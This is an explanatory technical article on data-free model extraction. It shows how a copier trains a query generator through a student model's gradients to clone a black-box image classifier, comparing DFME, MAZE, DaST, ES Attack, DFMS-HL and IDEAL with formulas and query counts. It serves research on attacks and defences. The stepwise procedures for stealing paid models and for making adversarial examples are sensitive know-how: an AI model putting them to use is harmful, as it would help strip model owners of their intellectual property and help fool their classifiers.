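# Training a query generator on a student model's gradients to copy a black-box classifier

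## How can a model be copied without its data, and why does that seem to need its gradients?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a model's behaviour by sending it inputs, recording its outputs and training a second model on the pairs. It became a practical concern when companies began to sell access to their models over the network. A customer might send a photograph and get back the answer "cat". The customer typically pays per query and sees neither the model's design nor its parameters, the numbers (often millions) set during training (Zhao, Li et al., 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). But each input and its answer form a labelled training example, and someone who collects enough of these can train their own model.

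Much of the research concerns image classifiers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, and 47 of them dealt with image classification. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copying without data is no longer confined to vision, but the methods relevant here were developed for vision.

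Finding the inputs is often the hard part, because the models most worth copying tend to have private training data. A copier without suitable data can train another network, a generator, to invent inputs. The obvious way to train the generator requires the hidden model's gradients, which the service does not reveal. In 2020, two groups estimated those gradients with extra queries. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) instead used gradients from the copier's own model.

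### Teacher, student and access

The terms "teacher" and "student" come from knowledge distillation, which compresses a large network (the teacher) by training a small one (the student) to reproduce its outputs. In extraction, the teacher is the protected model, also called the "victim" or "target", and the student is the copier's model, also called the "clone" or "substitute". The copier lacks the original training data and the access to the teacher's parameters that an owner has in ordinary distillation.

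White-box access means that the copier can read the teacher's parameters and compute anything that follows from them. Black-box access means that only the outputs are visible, and services differ in how much output they give. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels, from the name of the top class alone up to the raw scores for every class. Two of the levels recur throughout this field. A hard label is just the top class: "cat". A soft label is the full list of class probabilities: cat 0.62, dog 0.30, and so on down to truck. Classifiers produce the soft label from raw scores, or logits, $v_1, \dots, v_K$, one for each of $K$ classes, with the softmax function

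$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j}}.$$

The query budget is the number of inputs the copier can have the teacher label. Price and rate limits, which cap how fast a customer may send queries, both restrict it.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

A copy can be good in two ways. Write $t(x)$ for the class the teacher gives to an input $x$, $s(x)$ for the student's class and $y$ for the true one. Over $N$ test inputs, Oliynyk and colleagues define

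$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(s(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(s(x_i) = t(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it fails. Accuracy compares the student with the truth, and fidelity compares it with the teacher.

Fidelity and accuracy are different goals whenever the teacher makes mistakes. If the teacher is right on 90% of the test images, a student that matched it on every image would have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A student that classified every image correctly would have 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity, since it would disagree with the teacher on every image the teacher gets wrong. A copier who wants a free replacement for a paid service needs accuracy, while one who wants to test inputs meant to fool the teacher needs fidelity, because the student has to share the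 teacher's weaknesses.

More data may not raise a copy's fidelity beyond a certain point. Jagielski and colleagues trained a clothing-image classifier ten times on identical labels, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The resulting models agreed with one another on about 93.4% of test images. They conclude that even a copier with the teacher's exact training set could not exceed that figure. However, the limit is specific to that task, on which the models were only about 90% accurate. In the same paper, their best copy of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% fidelity.

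### What happens without the right inputs

A student's accuracy depends heavily on the images used to query the teacher. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Data-Free Model Extraction* before introducing their own method, DFME. One of their teachers classified CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks, with 95.5% accuracy. They trained students on this teacher's outputs for at most 50,000 images and varied the source of the images. Students reached 93.5% accuracy with photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection, 66.6% with photographs of house numbers, and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Random noise gave 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

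Their second teacher read house numbers from a benchmark called SVHN with 96.2% accuracy. A student trained using only noise as queries reached 84.1%. Truong and colleagues hypothesize that noise worked better here because the task is simpler, which seems plausible. Either way, someone copying a model cannot rely on noise for tasks harder than reading digits.

A generator is a network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, $x = G(z)$. It is meant to produce better queries than noise. *DiMEx* (2026) points out that a generator with random starting parameters produces images of pure noise, so any improvement depends on how the copier then trains it.

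Truong and colleagues, and at the same time Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, borrowed an aim from earlier work on distillation without data. The generator should produce images on which student and teacher disagree as much as possible. An image on which they already agree adds little to the student's training, while one on which they differ exposes an error to correct. With $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ for the full outputs of the two models and $L$ for a loss, a number that measures how far apart those outputs are, the aim is

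$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

The copier alternates between adjusting the student for a few steps to reduce its disagreement with the black-box classifier and adjusting the generator to increase that disagreement. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The real images in such a network are fixed, whereas here the generator's target changes because every correction to the student changes which images are worth generating.

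### The one factor that black-box access hides

Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient determines that direction. It lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every operation that led to it, multiplying slopes according to the chain rule of calculus, so those operations must be known.

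Take the student first. Its parameters, $\theta_S$, affect the loss only through the student's own output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_S} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial S(x)}\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial \theta_S}.$$

The teacher's output is a fixed set of numbers in this calculation. Changing the student doesn't change what the teacher returns for a given image, so one query per image gives the copier everything it needs from the teacher, which makes labelling easy under black-box access.

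The generator is a different matter. A change in its parameters, $\theta_G$, changes the image, and a changed image changes both outputs. Written out in full, the chain rule has two paths:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial S(x)}\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x} \;+\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial T(x)}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial T(x)}{\partial x}}_{\text{hidden}} \right) \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}.$$

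The copier can compute all of this except $\partial T(x)/\partial x$. It owns both the generator and the student, so it can compute the last factor and the path through $S(x)$. It can also compute $\partial L / \partial T(x)$ from the loss formula and the output that the teacher returned. The remaining term, $\partial T(x)/\partial x$, is the gradient of the teacher's output with respect to its input, which describes how each class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation cannot compute it without the teacher's parameters.

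A query is like an altimeter reading at a single spot. The student trains on a table of these readings, but walking uphill requires knowing which way the ground slopes, which a single reading doesn't show.

Kariyappa and colleagues write the rule more briefly, as $\partial L/\partial x$ times $\partial x/\partial\theta_G$, and place the difficulty in the first factor. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) likewise describes the difficulty as a need to backpropagate through the target, which black-box access makes impossible. The longer form of the rule shows that only one factor is hidden, and that it appears only because the generator's loss includes the teacher's output. A loss built on the student's output alone would not have this factor, which is what the student-gradient methods exploit.

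### Estimating the slope with extra queries

DFME and MAZE kept the teacher in the loss and estimated the gradient instead of computing it. They used forward differences, which evaluate a function at two points a small step apart and divide the change in value by the size of the step. This is a form of zeroth-order estimation, so called because it uses a function's values and none of its derivatives.

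1. The copier generates an image $x$, queries the teacher, and computes the loss $L(x)$ from the two outputs.
2. The copier draws a random direction $u$ of length one. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, this is a random pattern of slight brightening and darkening across all of them.
3. The copier adds a tiny amount of the pattern, $\epsilon = 0.001$ in both papers, queries the teacher on the altered image, and computes $L(x + \epsilon u)$.
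4. The change in the loss, divided by $\epsilon$, is the slope along that one direction. Multiplying it by $u$ turns it back into an image-shaped list of slopes.
5. The copier may repeat this for $m$ different directions and average the results.

As a formula, with $d$ for the number of values in the image,

$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\; u_i .$$

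A random direction in $d$ dimensions recovers, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient, so the factor $d$ makes the estimate correct on average. This estimate replaces $\partial L/\partial x$, and ordinary backpropagation carries it through the generator.

Both groups estimate slopes only for the image and use backpropagation to compute those for the generator's parameters. The generator has millions of parameters, so estimating their slopes by random probing would take far more queries. If the teacher accepts only pixel values between −1 and 1, a nudge could push a pixel outside that range. The generator's last operation squeezes every value into the range, so the copier adds the nudge just before that operation to keep the altered image valid.

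Truong and colleagues found that a single random direction, $m = 1$, was enough. From the resulting estimate, the copier learns little more than which way along that direction is uphill. When they flipped the estimate's sign at random half the time, the student never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the useful signal is in the sign.

### Which disagreement to measure

The two methods differ in the loss. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two lists of probabilities:

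$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} T_i(x)\,\log\frac{T_i(x)}{S_i(x)}.$$

Truong and colleagues argue that it serves the generator badly. As the student approaches the teacher, the slopes of the KL divergence with respect to the image shrink towards zero, and the generator's training signal fades with them. They give a mathematical justification, concede that it falls short of a rigorous proof, and then measure the shrinkage in a training run. Their own choice is the L1 loss, the sum of absolute differences between the teacher's logits $v_i$ and the student's logits $s_i$:

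$$L_{1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - s_i| .$$

This creates a new problem, because services that give soft labels usually give probabilities and keep the logits to themselves. The softmax function loses one piece of information on the way. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so taking logarithms of the probabilities returns the logits only up to an unknown constant, a different one for each image. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities:

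$$v_i^{*} = \log p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j .$$

If a model gives three classes logits of 2, 0 and −2, their probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the logarithms of those probabilities are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. Subtracting the mean, −2.143, from each logarithm gives back 2, 0 and −2. The recovery is exact because the original logits average to zero. Logits don't have to average to zero, but they came very close in the three network designs that Truong and colleagues checked, where the reconstruction error was around 0.00001 or less. Without subtracting the mean, the logarithms were off by about 4 or 5.

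With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, a student trained using the L1 loss with recovered logits reached 88.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.7% with the KL divergence in place of L1, and to 73.2% with L1 but without the correction.

### Seven queries where five would do

The price of the estimated slope is easy to work out. In each cycle DFME updates the student five times and the generator once. Counting one image per update, the student's updates take five queries. The generator's update takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the image and one for each nudged version, which makes two when $m = 1$. So a cycle costs seven queries, of which five (71%) train the student directly. For $n_S$ student updates and $n_G$ generator updates the student's share is

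$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S + (m+1)\,n_G}.$$

MAZE normally uses ten directions. For each image, the generator update takes eleven queries and the whole cycle takes sixteen, so the student's share falls to 31%. With 128 images in each batch, one cycle takes 2,048 queries. MAZE partly makes up for the student's smaller share by storing old images with their labels and training the student on them again. This uses no extra queries, and it raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

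Whether more directions are worth the extra queries is less clear than the formula suggests. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. Between one and ten directions, the count rose and fell without much pattern. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, found that with a fixed budget of 20 million queries on the same benchmark, using fewer than ten directions made the student worse. They also ran MAZE with the teacher's true gradients, which requires white-box access, and gained only 3.8% on average at reduced budgets and almost nothing at 30 million queries.

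If DFME could train its generator without any queries, the same student training would take about 14 million queries instead of 20 million. Any method that uses a tenth of DFME's queries or fewer must therefore get most of its advantage from more useful images or from using each label more than once. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier methods, including DFME, may need more than 100 queries for each sample, but DFME's published settings use two for each image that trains the generator and one for each image that trains the student.

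With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, DFME's student reached 88.1% accuracy, or 0.92 of the teacher's; with 30 million, it reached 0.94 of the teacher's. On the easier SVHN, it reached 95.2%, or 0.99 of the teacher's accuracy, with 2 million queries. These ratios compare accuracy but don't measure fidelity, which is how often the student and teacher agree. The CIFAR-10 teacher was right on 95.5% of images and the 20-million-query student on 88.1%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 83.6% to 92.6% of them. The query counts also exclude queries used to tune the method's settings, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, and they suspect that the results are sensitive to those settings.

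DFME's twenty million queries amount to 400 for each of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. Jagielski and colleagues gave their copier those images without the labels, and their student reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries to a teacher about as accurate as DFME's. Without the images, DFME used 80,000 times as many queries to reach about the same accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues reran DFME on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, the student reached only 51.3%.

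The MAZE figures should be treated with some caution. Kariyappa and colleagues report 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, or 0.97 of their teacher's accuracy. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the method from its description and reached at most 45.6% with 20 million queries. Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code, so the lower accuracy may be due to some detail of the reproduction.

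### Why a hard label reveals no slope

All of this assumes soft labels. Suppose the teacher's probability for "cat" is 0.6200 on some image and 0.6201 after a nudge of $\epsilon = 0.001$. With soft labels, the copier sees the change and divides it by $\epsilon$. With hard labels, the teacher returns "cat" both times and contributes nothing to the difference. The same is true for almost any image and direction, because such a small nudge rarely moves an image across the boundary between two classes. Any change in the loss then comes from the student, whose slope the copier could have computed without a query. When the nudge does cross the boundary, the label jumps, and dividing that jump by $\epsilon$ gives an enormous slope that is a poor guide to the teacher's behaviour nearby. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, therefore treat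 forward differences as a soft-label technique that performs much worse when only hard labels are available.

A hard label responds to small changes in an image only at the boundary between two classes. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) uses this in a method called ZSDB3KD, which has no generator network and works on each image separately. The copier starts with two noise images that the teacher classifies differently and finds the point on the straight line between them where the label flips, halving the search interval each time. It then sends the teacher many slightly altered versions of the image at that point, scores each one +1 or −1 according to its side of the boundary, and averages the alterations with those scores as weights. The average points across the boundary. The copier can use this direction to move along the boundary to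 the point nearest the original image, then push the image directly away from that point.

Wang repeats the push 40 times for digits and clothing and 100 times for CIFAR-10. Wang reasons that training images lie far from a well-trained teacher's boundaries, so noise pushed far from those boundaries should come to resemble the training images. On handwritten digits, the results become recognisable. Wang also builds a soft label for each image from the distances, giving another class more probability the closer the image lies to the boundary with that class.

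The method copies the teacher well on handwritten digits, where the student reached 96.5% accuracy against the teacher's 99.3%, but less well on CIFAR-10, where it reached 59.5% against 79.3%. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, put the number of queries it needs at 4,000 million. Wang gives no total, but the settings make a figure of that size plausible. The method uses 8,000 images for each class, or 80,000 for ten classes, and allows 5,000 queries for working out soft labels. If that allowance applies to each image, the soft labels alone take 400 million queries, before counting those used to produce the images. Zhang and colleagues report a lower figure, about 1,000 queries per soft label on handwritten digits, so the total is best read as a rough estimate.

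| Method | Teacher returns | Benchmark | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Ratio | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | soft labels | SVHN | 96.2% | 95.2% | 0.99 | 2 million |
| DFME | soft labels | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 | 20 million |
| MAZE | soft labels | SVHN | 95.3% | 93.9% | 0.99 | 5 million |
| MAZE | soft labels | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 0.97 | 30 million |
| ZSDB3KD | hard labels | CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 59.5% | 0.75 | about 4,000 million |

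The teachers differ from row to row, so the ratios are only loosely comparable. The query counts are also dated. *DiMEx* treats a budget below 100,000 queries as typical, and *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) describes data-free copying with fewer than 40,000.

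## How can the student's gradients stand in for the teacher's?

The hidden factor disappears if the copier puts the student where the teacher would otherwise stand in the generator's loss. Suppose the generator should produce images that the teacher calls "cat". The natural loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's prediction and that class. This is minus the logarithm of the probability of "cat", so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. With the student in the teacher's place, and $y$ for the intended class, the loss becomes

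$$L(x) = -\log S_y(x).$$

Only the path through the student remains in the chain rule, so backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, without querying the teacher. This calculation is the same whether the teacher gives hard or soft labels. The result is still an approximation, because it is the gradient of a different loss, whereas forward differences estimate the gradient of the right one. Following the student's gradient helps only where the student's scores rise and fall roughly as the teacher's do.

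### Choosing queries with the student's slopes

Researchers used a student's gradients to choose queries before they trained generators to do so. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wanted to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Computing those changes requires gradients, but their teachers returned only hard labels, so they trained a student and used its gradients instead. The student didn't learn when they queried the teacher with random noise, so they started from a small set of real images.

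In each round, the copier asks the teacher for the class $t(x)$ of every image and trains the student on the answers. The copier then makes one new image from each old one:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_{t(x)}(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, so every pixel's brightness changes by the same amount, $\lambda = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel gets brighter if that raises the student's score for the teacher's class, and darker if brightening it would lower the score. Papernot and colleagues called this Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes of all a model's outputs with respect to all its inputs. The copier differentiates the student's output for the class the teacher chose, rather than a loss.

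The set of images doubles in each round. In one test, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 images in six rounds. The student's accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, rose from 18.7% to 67.0%. The teacher, a model hosted by the company MetaMind, was 94.97% accurate. The student reached 81.2% when the set started with 150 real MNIST images instead. Periodically reversing the direction of the step improved the copy. They suggest that repeated steps in the same direction had pushed pixels out of the valid range.

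To find out why the student's gradients might be informative about the teacher, they also compared the signs of the two models' gradients, pixel by pixel, on MNIST test images. The signs were correlated, most strongly near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and the correlation grew as the student trained. This is early evidence for the substitution, but it comes from real digits, which a generator doesn't have at the start.

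### Two methods from 2020

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, also wanted adversarial examples but started without any images. Their generator has a separate branch for each class. The copier picks a class $n$ and noise $z$, the branch for that class turns the noise into a rough image, and shared layers finish it. To make the image fit the class, they first wrote the loss as the cross-entropy between the teacher's prediction and $n$. Training on this loss would require the teacher's gradients, so they replaced the teacher with the student. They justify this briefly by saying that the student's outputs approach the teacher's on the same inputs as training goes on.

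The complete generator loss has two terms,

$$L_G = e^{-d(T,S)} + 0.2\,\big(-\log S_n(x)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. The first term rewards disagreement, as DFME and MAZE do, and it still contains the teacher. Zhou and colleagues give no method for estimating the teacher's slope, and their algorithm has no queries for slightly altered images. Presumably they treat the teacher's answer as a constant, so that the gradient of this term also passes through the student alone. *DiMEx* lists DaST among the methods that use zeroth-order estimation, which doesn't fit the published algorithm.

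DaST's second loss term uses the student as a stand-in for the teacher, while its first rewards disagreement between the two. When the teacher returns hard labels, $d$ is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the teacher's label. If the teacher gives an image its intended class and the student gives that class probability $p$, then $e^{-d} = p$, and the loss for that image is $p - 0.2\log p$, which is lowest at $p = 0.2$. DaST therefore favours images that the student is unsure about, even though its second term alone would favour images that the student is certain of. If the teacher returns some other class, both terms push the student's prediction away from the teacher's label.

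In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) removed the contest and alternated between two steps. In the E-step ("estimate"), the copier has the teacher label a synthetic dataset and trains the student on those labels. In the S-step ("synthesise"), the copier builds the next dataset using only the student. Yuan and colleagues describe the student's gradients as "a proxy for updating the synthetic input data".

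They give two versions of the S-step:

- DNN-SYN trains a generator that receives both the noise and a class. The loss that passes through the student is the cross-entropy between its prediction and that class. A further term, which doesn't involve the student, penalises the generator for turning different noise into similar images.
- OPT-SYN has no generator. The copier starts with an image of pure noise, draws a random list of target probabilities (say, 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog"), and adjusts the pixels until the student's output comes close to the list. The loss is again cross-entropy, but the target can be a mixture of classes.

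OPT-SYN worked better in most of the experiments. It produced useful images from the student's gradients without a generator, which suggests that the generator is less essential to the method than the gradients.

### DFMS-HL and its pictures

Sanyal and colleagues state the idea most directly, saying that their method, DFMS-HL, uses the "gradients of the clone network as a proxy to the victim's gradients". The student has a smaller role in this method than in ES Attack. A third network, a discriminator, has the most influence on how the generated images look. It learns to distinguish them from existing images, called proxy data, which give the generator an image prior, a starting assumption about what images look like.

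In DFMS-HL, the generator's loss is the sum of an adversarial loss and a class-balance loss. The adversarial loss rewards images that the discriminator classifies as proxy images, and its gradient passes through the discriminator. The class-balance loss favours batches spread evenly over the classes, and only its gradient passes through the student. DFMS-HL does not assign each image an intended class, so it has no cross-entropy term comparing the student's prediction with one.

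The copier first trains an ordinary generative adversarial network on the proxy pictures, without querying the teacher. The teacher then labels 50,000 images, some proxy and some generated, and the copier trains a first student on these labels. The copier keeps this student fixed and continues training the generator, now with both losses. Finally, the copier uses another 50,000 queries to train a new student from scratch on images from the improved generator.

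After this preparation, the main loop alternates. The generator and discriminator take one step while the student stays fixed, and the student then takes one step on newly labelled images. The teacher answers queries only for the student's step. If the proxy collection has $N_P$ pictures and the loop runs for $E$ epochs, or rounds of training, the total is

$$2 \times 50{,}000 + E \times N_P .$$

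With 50,000 proxy pictures and 160 epochs, the main loop takes 8 million queries and the preparation adds 100,000.

Sanyal and colleagues tried several kinds of proxy data against a CIFAR-10 teacher with about 95.6% accuracy. The student reached 92.1% accuracy with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with the teacher's classes, and 85.5% with photographs from ten of those 40. They also wrote a program that draws triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles at random on a plain background. With 50,000 of these drawings, the student reached 84.5%. The choice of pictures mattered much more when the task was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, the student reached 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs as the proxy and 43.6% with drawings.

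Sanyal and colleagues count the version with drawings as data-free because it uses no additional data, but Beetham and colleagues write that the drawings break "the truly data-free setting". The photographs are easier to judge because they come from a collection closely related to CIFAR-10, in the same format. A method that needs them is data-free only in the loose sense that it avoids the teacher's own classes.

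The objection has some force even though the drawings contain no real data, because they still reflect knowledge about photographs. Sanyal and colleagues observe that, as training proceeds, the shapes merge and begin to look like an object in front of a background. That description fits a CIFAR-10 photograph much better than, say, a medical scan. The design of the drawings also affects the result. In tests against another CIFAR-10 teacher, large shapes alone gave 80.3%, small shapes alone 56.3%, and both together 85.9%. A copier with no real test images would struggle to tell which design was best.

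The pictures also appear to contribute at least as much to accuracy as the student's gradients. In a smaller experiment with drawings, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1% when Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator. They put the gain from the class-balance loss, the only loss that uses the student's gradients, at about 6 percentage points. DFMS-HL is thus weaker evidence for the substitution than its description implies. A clearer test would need to exclude the pictures.

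### IDEAL line by line

IDEAL uses no real images and no discriminator, and its entire generator loss passes through the student. Most of its design comes from an earlier paper with the same first author, Jie Zhang, *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). That paper starts from the cross-entropy between the teacher's prediction and a randomly chosen class, replaces the teacher with the student, adds a class-balance term, and restarts the generator in every epoch. Zhang and colleagues present IDEAL's use of the student as a departure from methods that relied on the teacher. It does differ from DFME and MAZE in this way, but DaST and ES Attack had already replaced the teacher with the student.

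IDEAL differs mainly in using the teacher more sparingly. One epoch with a batch of $B$ images goes as follows, and only step 6 uses the teacher.

1. The copier restarts the generator by giving its parameters new random values. Zhang and colleagues describe this step in their text but leave it out of their algorithm listing.
2. The copier draws $B$ lists of random numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_B$, and $B$ intended classes, $y_1, \dots, y_B$, with every class equally likely. The generator receives only the random numbers. The intended classes enter the loss and nothing else, whereas DaST and DNN-SYN also supply the class to the generator.
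3. The copier freezes the student. Its parameters stay fixed while the generator trains, but gradients can still pass through it.
4. The generator produces images and the student classifies them. The copier computes a loss from the student's predictions, combining a confidence term and a class-balance term, and backpropagates it through the student into the generator. The copier then adjusts the generator's parameters. Steps 2 and 4 repeat with new random numbers and classes, five times in all for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10.
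5. The copier draws new random numbers and generates one more batch, this time without intended classes.
6. The copier sends each image in this batch to the teacher once and records the hard label.
7. The copier unfreezes the student and adjusts its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy between its predictions and the teacher's labels. The next epoch starts again at step 1.

The student keeps its parameters from one epoch to the next, but the generator is reinitialized each epoch and produces only one batch. Unlike in DFME, the generator is not trained against the student across epochs, and the copier can stop training it after a few steps, before its images fit the student's own errors too closely.

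The labels in step 6 also limit the damage from a bad gradient. Suppose the student classifies green blurs as frogs, so the generator produces green blurs. If the teacher labels them "deer", the student trains on "deer", not the intended "frog". Using the student's gradients therefore affects which images the copier sends to the teacher, but not how those images are labeled.

### What the stated budget counts

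Since each epoch sends one batch to the teacher, and each image in it once, the number of queries is

$$Q = B \times E,$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use batches of 250 and a budget of 250,000, which allows 1,000 epochs. MNIST gets 25,000 queries, or 100 epochs with batches of the same size. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, the batches contain 1,000 images and the budget is 2 million, or 2,000 epochs.

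The number of generator steps doesn't appear in the formula. With ten steps per epoch, a CIFAR-10 run produces 2.5 million images that go only to the student, along with the 250,000 that the teacher labels. Doubling the steps would take more computing time but no more queries. If each of those 2.5 million images took two queries, as in DFME's gradient estimate with one direction, the run would need 5.25 million queries, 21 times as many.

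The formula also depends on discarding the images from step 4. Zhang, Li and colleagues save the batch from every generator step and use all of them to train the student against the teacher, so more generator steps mean more images for the teacher to label. IDEAL's listing avoids this by generating a separate batch for the teacher after the generator has finished training.

The listing doesn't specify how much training the student gets from each label. Taken literally, it gives the student one update per epoch, so a CIFAR-10 run would consist of 1,000 updates, each on images the student sees only once. Someone copying the classifier could store the labelled images and train on them repeatedly without more queries, but the listing doesn't include this step. The formula therefore gives the stated number of queries for the algorithm as written, and later researchers have disputed that number.

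### Starting from a random student

The student's parameters are random at the start, so its gradients carry no information about the teacher. The loop can still start because step 7 doesn't depend on those gradients being right. The teacher labels any valid image, however strange, and its label is correct by definition because the aim is to copy the teacher.

Suppose a teacher classifies images as "light" or "dark" by their average brightness, while the first student uses only one corner pixel. Backpropagation through this student yields images with a very bright or very dark corner pixel and roughly random values elsewhere. The teacher labels these images by average brightness, so training on the labels shifts the student's reliance from the corner pixel toward the other pixels. In the next epoch, backpropagation through the student brightens or darkens more of the image, so the student's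 gradients are a better guide to what affects the teacher's output.

This works only if the first images receive different labels. If the teacher labeled them all "dark", the student would learn to predict "dark" every time. The class-balance term can't prevent this at the start because it measures balance from the student's predictions, and the student is still random.

This risk exists on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, where the student that Truong and colleagues trained on noise did no better than guessing. A generator trained for a few steps through a random student may not produce much better images than noise. Yuan and colleagues start ES Attack with a dataset of pure noise and a random student, and find that training on random images alone fails to copy the teacher, while repeated rounds of synthesis succeed. So the first batch does not have to teach the student much, as long as it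 improves the next one, though none of these papers proves that it always will.

The methods differ in how much help they give the first student.

| Method | What the copier differentiates through the student | First images the teacher labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | the student's score for the teacher's class | a small set of real images |
| DaST | cross-entropy with the intended class, and disagreement with the teacher | output of an untrained generator |
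| ES Attack | cross-entropy with an assigned class or list of probabilities | pure noise |
| DFMS-HL | class balance only | proxy pictures and imitations of them |
| IDEAL | cross-entropy with the intended class, and class balance | output of a generator trained for a few steps through a random student |

Among the methods with a generator, DFMS-HL prepares its student the most. After the first round of labelling, before any alternation, the student reached 44.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with grey drawings and 37.3% with coloured ones. IDEAL's first student has no such preparation.

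*DiMEx* calls the thousands of queries that a copier uses before an untrained generator's images become informative a "cold start". This criticism applies only partly to IDEAL. IDEAL restarts its generator in every epoch, but it trains the generator through the student before the copier sends any of the generator's images to the teacher, so the restarts use no queries. IDEAL wastes queries because the student starts untrained. If the student learned nothing in the first ten epochs, the copier would waste 2,500 queries, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 query budget.

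*DiMEx* avoids the cold start by replacing the untrained generator with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator already trained on a vast number of pictures, so even the first query looks like a natural image. After 2,000 queries, the student agreed with a house-number teacher on 52.1% of images. Because Stable Diffusion learned from real photographs, the method is even harder to call "data-free" than one that uses drawings of triangles.

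## What do the confidence and class-balance terms make the generator produce?

IDEAL trains its generator to produce images that the student classifies confidently, in batches that cover all the classes about equally. Zhang and colleagues write each aim as a loss. For a batch of $B$ images, where $y_i$ is the intended class of image $x_i$, the confidence loss is the average cross-entropy between the student's prediction and that class:

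$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log S_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The class-balance loss depends only on the student's average prediction over the batch, $\bar{S}$:

$$\bar{S}_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} S_k(x_i), \qquad L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{S}_k \log \bar{S}_k .$$

The sum in $L_{\text{bal}}$ is the negative entropy of the average prediction. Entropy measures how evenly a list of probabilities covers the classes. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, if every class has $1/K$. Minimising the negative entropy therefore pushes the average towards equal shares. Because the averaging comes before the logarithm, each prediction can still be confident, provided that different images fall into different classes. The generator's full loss is

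$$L_G = L_{\text{conf}} + \lambda L_{\text{bal}}, \qquad \lambda = 5.$$

*Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already used this class-balance loss, with the same factor of $1/K$ and the same weight of 5. Its method, DAFL, compresses a teacher that gradients can pass through, so the loss is computed from the teacher's predictions. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose the weight by testing on 10,000 real MNIST images, which someone copying a classifier without data wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues keep the weight at 5 by default and report no results for other values.

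The factor of $1/K$ weakens the balance term as the number of classes grows. The effective weight on the entropy is $5/K$, or 0.5 for ten classes and 0.05 for a hundred. Going from a completely one-sided average to a perfectly even one lowers the generator's loss by 1.15 with ten classes but by only 0.23 with a hundred, even though the confidence loss tends to be larger with a hundred.

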